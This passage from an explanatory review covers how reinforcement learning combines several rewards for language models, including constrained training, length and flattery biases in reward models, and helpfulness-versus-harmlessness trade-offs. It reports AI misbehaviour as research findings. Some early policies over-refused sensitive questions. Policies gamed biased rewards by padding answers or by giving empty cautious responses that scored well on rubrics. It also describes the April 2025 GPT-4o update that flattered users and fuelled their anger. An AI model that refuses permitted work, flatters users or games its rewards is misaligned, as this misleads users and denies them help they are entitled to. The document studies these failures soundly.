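Liang and colleagues tested a similar rule by training on the product of the rewards, which for yes-or-no rewards is nonzero only when a response earns all of them. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, training on the product raised correct format to 98.3% on ScienceQA, where the model answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. On GPQA, where it answered only 28% correctly, correct format stayed at 38.0%, compared with 77.5% when training on the sum. This fits the idea that a condition works poorly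 when the first reward is rare, although the model trained on a different set of questions. On tool calling, a larger model reached 88.2% correct format with the product, compared with 64.4% with the sum.

Multiplying graded scores can also weaken the signal. If one score is 0.05, raising the other from 0.4 to 0.6 adds only 0.01 to their product. *AP-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to reconstruct impaired speech, avoids this by adding the logarithm of one score to the other.

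A different problem arises when most answers earn the first reward. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a reward of 1 for a right answer no longer than the median right answer in its group, 0.5 for a longer right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If half the right answers are short and a fraction $p$ of all answers are right, the group's mean reward is $0.75p$. A long right answer falls below the mean once $p$ exceeds two thirds, which takes at least 11 right answers in a group of 16. Training then makes long right answers less likely. *Think Twice* prevents this by raising any negative advantage of a right answer to zero, while still reinforcing short right answers. Liu and colleagues' conditioned reward has the same threshold at equal weights if half the right answers are short, because its totals of 2, 1 and 0 are double the rewards in *Think Twice*.

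Conditioning also makes errors in the first reward more harmful. If a checker wrongly rejects a short, correct answer, the plain sum still gives 1 for length, while the conditioned reward gives nothing. If the checker accepts a lucky guess, it can receive both rewards.

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on multiple-choice questions about where things are in images, a task where a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. After ordinary GRPO, the reasoning contradicted the final answer in about a quarter of responses. Adding rewards for consistency and accurate description reduced the contradictions but also lowered answer accuracy. Multiplying the rewards made both accuracy and reasoning quality worse, so conditioning does not always resolve competition between rewards.

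### Weights that change during training

A developer can also let the weights follow the model's progress. CTWA, SAW, AMRP and the saturation-based weights of Wang and colleagues all do this using statistics of the rewards. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use gradients instead. Their method starts from equal weights and repeats these steps:

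1. Generate responses and score them on every reward.
2. Calculate a separate gradient $g_i$ for each reward, using only the model's middle layers to save computation.
3. Calculate each reward's influence, $I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k$.
4. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta I_i/\mu}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
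5. Update the model on the newly weighted sum.

A reward's influence is the squared length of its own gradient plus that gradient's overlap with the other rewards' gradients. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or if learning it also helps the others. A reward that opposes the others tends to lose weight, which would be a mistake if the developer cared about it most.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and adjusted the weights during training. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. Under GRPO, the best checkpoints with adjusted weights averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.98. Fixed equal weights gave 83.0%, 861 tokens and 0.96. However, the same fixed weights gave 83.2% and 687 tokens in another experiment in the paper, with a different learning-rate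 schedule and normal clipping. Most of the saving in length may therefore come from a weak baseline.

The paper's other method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies every reward by a common factor, which is larger after a checkpoint that extends the set of best compromises found so far. Standard GRPO should cancel this factor when it divides by the standard deviation. Yet GRPO runs with and without the factor differed by as much as 1.8 points of accuracy and 82 tokens, so chance alone may produce gaps of that size.

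Lu and colleagues also argue against fixed weights on theoretical grounds, because fixed weights cannot reach every point on some Pareto fronts. Suppose one policy scores 90% on accuracy and 20% on brevity, a second scores 20% and 90%, and a third scores 50% on both. Whatever the weights, the first or second policy has a higher weighted total than the third. But a model that behaved like the first policy half the time and like the second the other half would average 55% on both, which beats the third. Language models sample their responses, so they can probably approximate such mixtures, and this limitation may matter less in practice.

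### Limits enforced by a multiplier

With a fixed weight, the developer sets the price of breaking a limit and finds out afterwards how often the model breaks it. In constrained training the developer sets an acceptable rate and the algorithm looks for the price. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

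where $J_R$ is the policy's average main reward, $J_{C_k}$ is its average cost of type $k$, $d_k$ is the limit on that cost and $\lambda_k$ is the multiplier, which acts as a price.

For example, a developer might allow 5% of responses to exceed 4,000 tokens. After each batch, the algorithm measures the share of over-long responses, subtracts 0.05, multiplies the difference by a step size, and adds the result to the multiplier. If 30% of responses are over-long and the step size is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.025. The next policy update then penalises length more heavily. When the share drops below 5%, the multiplier falls, though never below zero. If the multiplier settles at a positive value, the share must be 5%. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives the same result for agents with spending limits, using a separate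 multiplier for each budget.

Under GRPO, this works better if the algorithm normalises the main reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues show that normalising the total divides every term by a number that depends on all the multipliers. In a group whose responses differ only in length, the multiplier on the length cost cancels, just as the fixed weight did, so raising it has no effect on that group.

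Kancheti and colleagues used constraints after adding and multiplying rewards had failed. They set minimum average scores for consistency and accurate description, and increased the weight on any score that fell below its minimum. They counted consistency only for responses with correct answers, so the model could not meet the constraint with coherent but wrong responses. Contradictions between reasoning and answer fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, and accuracy was higher than under ordinary GRPO. A language-model judge supplied the consistency reward in training, so some of the improvement may reflect what that kind of judge accepts. Safe RLHF applies the same constrained approach to helpfulness and harm.

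Once the multipliers stop changing, the policy update is the same as for a sum of the rewards with the multipliers as fixed weights. A constraint therefore spares the developer a search for the right weights, but it does not reduce the trade-off between the rewards. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing until the constraint outweighs the main reward, unless the developer caps the multiplier, as Kancheti and colleagues did.

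### Separate policies combined token by token

PRISM, a method by Liang and colleagues, keeps the rewards separate during training. It learns one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that imitates responses that fail on any of them. All the policies are the same language model with different learned prefixes, which are short sequences of trainable inputs.

To choose the next token, each policy gives every possible token a score, called a logit. PRISM combines the scores as

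$$z = \sum_{k} \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}$$

where $z_k^{+}$ comes from the positive policy for reward $k$, $z^{-}$ comes from the negative policy, and the developer chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$. PRISM samples one token from the combined scores, adds it to every policy's copy of the response and repeats. In training, the combined policy generates the responses, but each positive policy learns only from its own reward. Updates to the negative policy change only its prefix, which protects the shared model from learning bad responses.

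PRISM's derivation starts from a weighted sum of rewards with a penalty for failing on any one of them. The ideal policy for this objective is a product of single-reward policies, and adding logits corresponds to multiplying probabilities. This factorisation is exact for whole responses but only approximate token by token, because the product must be rescaled differently after each partial response. PRISM therefore aims for much the same objective as a weighted sum, and any advantage must come from easier training or the extra penalty.

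The paper's overall score averages format, accuracy and the share of responses that satisfy both, across ScienceQA and GPQA. PRISM led the best competing method by 17.8 points with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, but mostly on format. On GPQA, it scored 81.3% on format against the best competitor's 27.7%, and 33.0% on accuracy against 30.8%. The paper reports an 8.0-point lead with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but it averages PRISM's three GPQA scores incorrectly. The correct average is 47.6, not 58.5, which reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the lead was 0.6 points.

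In a tool-calling comparison that isolates the effect of keeping the policies separate, using one positive policy for all the rewards lowered the format score from 95.2% to 94.0% and the two accuracy measures by 1 to 2 points. PRISM's clearer practical benefit is that developers can change the weights after training. Raising the weight on the correctness, format and length policies in turn from 0.25 to 0.55 gave the highest score on the corresponding measure.

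### How much of one good is worth how much of another

All of these methods need a value judgement that the training data cannot supply. A fixed weight sets how much of one reward is worth giving up for a gain in another, and PRISM takes that trade-off as an input when the model is in use. A condition ranks one reward above another but still needs a weight, and a constraint needs a limit. Dynamic weighting also needs a judgement, because its update rule favours whichever rewards currently produce large, compatible gradients, and a developer has no particular reason to value that.

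In Liu and colleagues' experiment, switching from plain to conditioned GDPO at equal weights raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points but also raised the share of over-long answers by 12.1 points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much longer answers matter to the people who wait or pay for them. Better training can rule out some options, such as conditioned GRPO at a weight of 0.25, which was less accurate than conditioned GDPO at full weight and went over the limit four times as often. But neither of the two GDPO runs was better on both accuracy and length, so better training doesn't settle the choice between them.

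Lu and colleagues had the same problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell consistently as responses got shorter, and dynamic weighting was less effective. They leave to future work which objective to prioritise when objectives truly conflict.

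## Whether the most easily measured quality crowds out the rest

A reward can be easy to measure but hard to earn. A proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, gives an exact result with little compute, but a policy may need long training before it produces a single valid proof. Until then, the checker has no influence on training. By contrast, nobody can measure helpfulness exactly, but a policy may easily raise a reward model's rough estimate of it with confident wording and bullet points.

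People worried that measured qualities would crowd out unmeasured ones long before language models existed. Economists have a precise model of this problem, which is about measurement and has little to do with how hard the measured task is.

### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them well. One of their examples is paying teachers based on test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speech.

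Suppose a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into tested skills and $t_2$ into untested ones, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The school sees only a noisy measure of the tested skills, $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, and pays a fixed wage plus $\alpha x$. The teacher raises $t_1$ until a little more of it costs as much as it pays, so $C_1 = \alpha$, where the subscript means the rate of change with respect to $t_1$. Untested work pays nothing, so $C_2 = 0$. The teacher still does some of it, because people may enjoy work up to a point. The best pay rate for the school is then

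$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the school, $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The important term, $C_{12}$, measures how much harder effort on one task becomes as the teacher puts more into the other. If it is positive, the tasks compete and the school should pay less for test results, but if it is negative, they help each other and the school should pay more.

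In a numerical example, $C = \tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + \tfrac12 t_1 t_2 - 6(t_1 + t_2)$, where the last term represents the teacher's enjoyment of the work. The last two columns show the value of the teaching before subtracting any costs.

| Pay rate for test results | Effort on tested skills | Effort on untested skills | Value if both count equally | Value if untested skills count three times as much |
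|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |

Higher pay for test results always shifts effort towards the tests, but whether this is a mistake depends on what the untested skills are worth. With an exact measure, the formula gives a best pay rate of 0.5 when tested and untested skills count equally, and −0.5, a penalty for good results, when untested skills count three times as much. In the second case, a school that can't sensibly impose a penalty would pay a flat wage.

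Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a worker who doesn't care how effort is divided between tasks. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, any bonus for the measured task draws all effort away from the unmeasured one, and a fixed wage is best even when the worker is indifferent to risk. They use this to explain why home-renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The finishing date is easy to check, but the bonus would draw effort away from attention to detail, which is hard to check.

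### How far a policy resembles the worker

The analogy works best when a resource is scarce. In the maths runs with strict length limits, tokens were scarce, like a teacher's hours, and accuracy fell most on problems that needed long working. The analogy also explains why a quality that no reward measures may decline without anyone intending it.

But a policy has no fixed amount of effort and no dislike of work. Learning one task often improves another, as when a format reward made answers more accurate. The economic model can represent this with a negative $C_{12}$, but then it predicts no crowding out. The teacher also knows the pay scheme and can respond to any part of it, whereas a policy learns only from differences between the responses it samples.

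An employer should tie less pay to a noisily measured task, because a cautious worker wants compensation for the risk. In GRPO on a plain sum of rewards, noise instead increases a reward's influence by increasing its spread.

### Length as an accidental reward

The best-known case of crowding out in preference training involves response length, which nobody had set out to reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of preference data. Responses grew longer each time, so the researchers sorted them into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target length. The win rates are against the model before RL, as judged by language models instead of humans.

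| Preference data | Tokens before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers rated by people) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (synthetic dialogue preferences) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers. Even if the judges also liked long answers, that can't fully explain the similar win rates. The length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight responses from the untrained model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding, so the model had to add content to make its answers longer.

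They trace the problem to the reward model. On WebGPT, it scored the answer people preferred higher only 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training pairs by length reduced the correlation to −0.13 but also reduced accuracy to 52.6%. The reward model had apparently learned little about quality except that longer answers tend to be better. Length therefore dominated because the reward model measured quality poorly, not because length is easy to measure.

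### What newer reward models favour

Reward models no longer all favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on pairs of right and wrong answers to school maths problems. The right answers were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa did little better than chance when the right answer was concise, but usually chose the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

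Other surface features still affect reward models' judgments. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the right answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly, the models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time.

People like some of these features too, so a reward model that favours them isn't always wrong. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested when it is by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Preference models favoured the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but the choices of the reward models among them differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of these pairs, because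 people mostly preferred the lists as well. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. General-purpose models acting as judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

A small imbalance in the training data can produce a large bias. In the training data for the four reward models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. *Eliminating Inductive Bias* shows the effect more directly.

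In an experiment reported in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers mislabelled bold text as better in 0.7% of training pairs and lists as better in 1.4%. The resulting reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

### Penalising length directly

Length is easy to count, so developers can subtract a length penalty from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, taking up to 8 points off the reward model's score for every 100 tokens. They used four random seeds per setting.

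| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, but the model's stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected training from one flaw in the reward model to another. Hedges take up tokens and reward models score them lower, so both the pressure to be brief and the reward favour dropping them.

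The runs without a penalty stayed at the original accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear that it did so through overconfidence. Shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact, and a large penalty also reduces the reward model's influence, as any reward with a wide spread does.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scoring a fixed set of responses can't reveal this kind of failure. They construct four starting policies for which the corrected reward gets identical results on the fixed set. Training on that reward improves one policy without side effects, improves another but makes a different bias worse, and harms the other two. To detect the failure, a developer therefore has to train a policy, or at least select among its responses, and then measure several qualities. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to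 show that it removed a bias without causing another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had this problem in April 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following week, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

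OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift.

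Under the covariance law, changes that each look harmless could add up in this way. In an invented example, agreeing with the user has a covariance of −0.20 with the total reward, so training discourages it. Three changes to the rewards or the data each raise this covariance by 0.08. With any one change it is −0.12, and with any two it is −0.04, but with all three it is +0.04 and training starts to encourage agreement, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

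OpenAI's tests of the combined model also missed the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The metrics for those A/B tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the new reward used. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

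OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no ablation (a set of comparison runs that each leave out one change) and did not disclose the weights on its rewards. The incident is good evidence that a new reward can upset a balance that developers were unknowingly relying on, but weaker evidence that the thumbs reward was the main cause. Even if it was, the case doesn't show whether this was because ratings are easy to collect or because agreement is easy to produce.

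### A writing score and a constraint check

Experiments that mix checked and judged rewards offer better comparisons. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B for creative writing using a reward model for literary quality and a pass-or-fail check on constraints such as word limits. They tried each reward alone, an equal-weight average of the two, and their own method. ComplexBench and IFEval both test instruction following, and ComplexBench combines several constraints in one prompt.

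| Training | WritingBench (quality) | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Equal-weight average | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without group filtering | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The two single-reward runs closely match the economic model. Rewarding quality made the model worse at following constraints, and rewarding constraints made it write worse. When Liao and colleagues averaged the rewards, quality, the vaguer one, came out ahead. The model kept the whole gain on WritingBench and about 60% of the gain on a second writing test, but lost the gain on ComplexBench. The constraint check was less exact than it sounds, because it was done by a language model following a prompt.

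RLMR subtracts a penalty from every response that breaks a constraint, just large enough to put it below the group's average. For $n$ responses with writing scores $r_i$, of which $k$ break a constraint, the penalty is at least

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n - k}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the best score among the offending responses and $\gamma$ is the minimum gap below the average. Suppose three responses have scores that add up to 19, and the only one that breaks a constraint scores 8. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$. The offending response drops to 4, the average drops to 5, and training discourages that response however well written it is.

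This has much the same effect as a conditioned reward. RLMR beat averaging on all three tests in the table, even without filtering out uninformative groups, so a better combination could recover some performance lost by averaging. But with a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, RLMR scored slightly lower than averaging on ComplexBench (52.4% against 53.9%).

Other methods also give the checked reward priority. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) ties a reward model's scores to a rule-based correctness check, so that the scores add finer detail to the check's result. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) reduces the length reward on instruction-following prompts when a response scores below 0.5 for following the instructions.

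### Maths and chat prompts in one run

Developers can also keep the two kinds of reward on separate prompts. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend that firms give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In a mixed training run, though, the same model has to perform both kinds of task.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts per run. They scored maths answers with an exact check and chat replies with a reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended replies, using a language model to pick the winner.

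| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths only, exact check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat only, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Half of each, each with its own reward | 81.0% | 14.1% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
| Half of each, reward model for both | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% | 76.6% |

Training on the exactly measured reward alone also improved conversation, raising the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, although training on the reward model raised it far more. The chat run was trained without any answer checking and still nearly matched the maths run on MATH-500. The mixed run kept the full gain on MATH-500, nearly all of it on AIME and Arena-Hard, and about three quarters of it on AlpacaEval.

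Part of the shortfall on AlpacaEval comes from having half as many chat prompts. The exact check seems to account for the rest, since a run that used the reward model for both halves scored 7.5 points higher. But in the run with two rewards, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the scale of the exact check, and another divisor might have changed the balance between the two rewards. They also started from a base model that could barely hold a conversation, and a model already good at chat would have more of that ability to lose.

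### Turning a vague quality into a checklist

Rubrics try to make hard-to-measure qualities measurable. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposes them partly because preference-based reward models tend to overfit superficial features. In the scoring rule in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a response earns credit for each desired property it has and for each undesirable one it avoids:

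$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the judging model finds property $k$ in the response and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has two desired properties with weights 3 and 2 and one fault with weight −5. A response that says nothing useful but avoids the fault scores 0.5, the same as one that has both desired properties and commits the fault. So when some responses in a group commit the fault, a cautious, empty response can do as well as a useful, flawed one.

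The scores also depend on which model applies the rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but acknowledges that rubric rewards depend strongly on the verifier's quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and changed only the judging model, which changed the trained policy.

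## Helpfulness and harmlessness in preference-trained models

Developers who want a model to be both helpful and harmless usually train it on people's judgements. If annotators just picked the better of two responses, each would have to decide how much risk a useful answer is worth. Developers therefore often collect two sets of comparisons, one about helpfulness and one about harm. They can train one reward model on both sets, so that each set's share of the data acts as its weight, or train two reward models and choose a formula to combine their scores.

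### One reward model for both goals

Anthropic took the first route in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one in training. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

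To see how far the goals conflict, they trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the share about harmlessness from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so its preferences there were often the reverse of the right ones, such as favouring detailed answers to requests that call for a refusal.

Larger reward models were better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a larger model is better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so it can apply a different standard to each. If so, part of the conflict between the two goals comes from the reward model's limited ability.

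RL on these scores initially made harmlessness dominant. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The policy's scores on harmlessness prompts were near the top of the range in the human comparisons, but its scores on helpfulness prompts were only typical. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

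Their explanation is that harmlessness is probably easier to learn. A policy can score very well on harmful requests by recognising them and replying that it can't answer, whereas a helpful answer is different for every question. This is plausible, but they present it as an expectation, not a measured result.

The data collection method made the problem worse. Crowdworkers always continued with the more harmful response, so the conversations deteriorated, and after the first turn the reward model's training data contained few good replies to harmful requests. The reward model could learn that a refusal is better than a dangerous answer, but not that explaining the danger, or talking the user out of it, is better than a bare refusal. Those prompts also carried no reward for helpfulness, so once the policy refused them all, training did little to improve its replies further. The refusals then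 probably spread to merely sensitive questions through the model's shared parameters.

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RL. This changes how often each goal affects an update without changing the scores, so it is fairly direct evidence that the balance of prompts helped determine which goal dominated. Their later models were very helpful and much less harmful than models trained only for helpfulness.

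### Two reward models and a switch

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data. The safety model learned from a mix of 90% harmlessness comparisons, including Anthropic's, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons presumably helped it rank pairs of safe responses.

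During RL, each response received only one of the two scores. Writing $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the combined reward is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is flagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On prompts that Meta had flagged as likely to draw out unsafe responses, the reward is the safety model's score alone, so helpfulness counts only to the extent that the safety model learned to score helpful responses higher. On all other prompts, the reward is the helpfulness score, unless the safety score is below 0.15, in which case the safety score replaces it. Raising the threshold or flagging more prompts would make the safety score determine the reward more often.

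A switch like this doesn't strictly rank safety above helpfulness. Suppose one response to an unflagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14, which is low enough to be used as its reward. A refusal with a safety score of 0.9 is rewarded for helpfulness instead, and if its helpfulness score is 0.05, training would favour the less safe response. The conditioned rewards used for maths avoid this problem because they add a bonus to the more important reward instead of replacing it.

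### A limit on average harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the two kinds of label used to train the cost model. From comparisons, it learned to give the more harmful of two responses a higher cost, and from safe-or-unsafe labels, it learned to give unsafe responses a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero. The policy is then trained to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit $d$ on the average cost. As in other constrained training, a multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit, so a response with helpfulness score $r$ and cost $c$ is worth $r - \lambda(c - d)$.

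*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which adapts the method to models that take images, gives the details of a similar training procedure. The algorithm computes separate advantages $\hat{A}_r$ for helpfulness and $\hat{A}_c$ for cost, then combines them and updates the multiplier as

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\hat{A}_r - \lambda \hat{A}_c}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad \ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

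where $J_C$ is the recent average cost relative to the limit and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, helpfulness has 80% of the weight, and if $\lambda$ is 4, harm has 80%. Harm therefore becomes dominant while the policy is over the limit, and helpfulness becomes dominant once the policy is safely under it.

The multiplier responds slowly when it is small, because the size of each step depends on $\lambda_k$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by 22% but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 2%. A policy that has been under the limit for a long time could therefore become harmful for a while before the penalty grows large enough to correct it.

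Safe RLHF limits the average cost across responses, so harmless responses can compensate for a harmful one. If the limit is 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of +9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs.

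Judging harm separately may also make the goals look less opposed. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a related dataset and an early use of the method, found no significant correlation between a response's helpfulness score and whether annotators had labelled it safe. But in Bai and colleagues' data, training on one goal gave results far below chance on the other. Part of that opposition may come from using different prompts for the two goals. A weak correlation across a whole dataset, as in *BeaverTails*, could also hide strong conflicts on particular prompts.

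### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) ran a controlled study of this conflict, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, using the published version of Bai and colleagues' comparisons. They trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons or both, using three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, up to 1.7 billion parameters. They used three random seeds for each combination, making 54 models in all.

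The evaluation covers 25 tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, 17 on helpfulness and eight on harmlessness. In each task, a reward model has to score a better response above one or more worse ones. The table gives average accuracy on some of the tasks that compare two responses, where guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Helpful model | Harmless model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
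| AlpacaEval, easy pairs (following instructions) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar, natural pairs (following instructions) | 61.4% | 44.4% | 57.2% |
| LLMBar, adversarial "neighbour" pairs | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| Dangerous requests, refusal is better | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| XSTest, refusal is better | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, answering is better | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

On helpfulness, the mixed model nearly matched the helpful model, averaging 50.3% over the 17 tasks against 51.3%. It lost much more on prompts where it had to decide whether to refuse, and neither goal clearly dominated there. On the five tasks where refusing is always better, it averaged 66%, 30 points below the harmless model. On the two tasks where a prompt only sounds dangerous and answering is better, it averaged 61%, 31 points below the helpful model.

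Tanwar and Atanasova also measure "retention", which is the share of items that the mixed model got right out of those that at least one specialist got right. It averages 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks, which they describe as low. However, when the specialists disagree about two responses, one of them must be right, so the mixed model loses retention whenever it agrees with the wrong one. A model that guessed at random on such pairs would have a retention of about 0.5. Retention was 0.96 on the hard AlpacaEval pairs but 0.24 on the adversarial LLMBar pairs in the table, where the mixed model mostly made the same mistakes as the helpful model.

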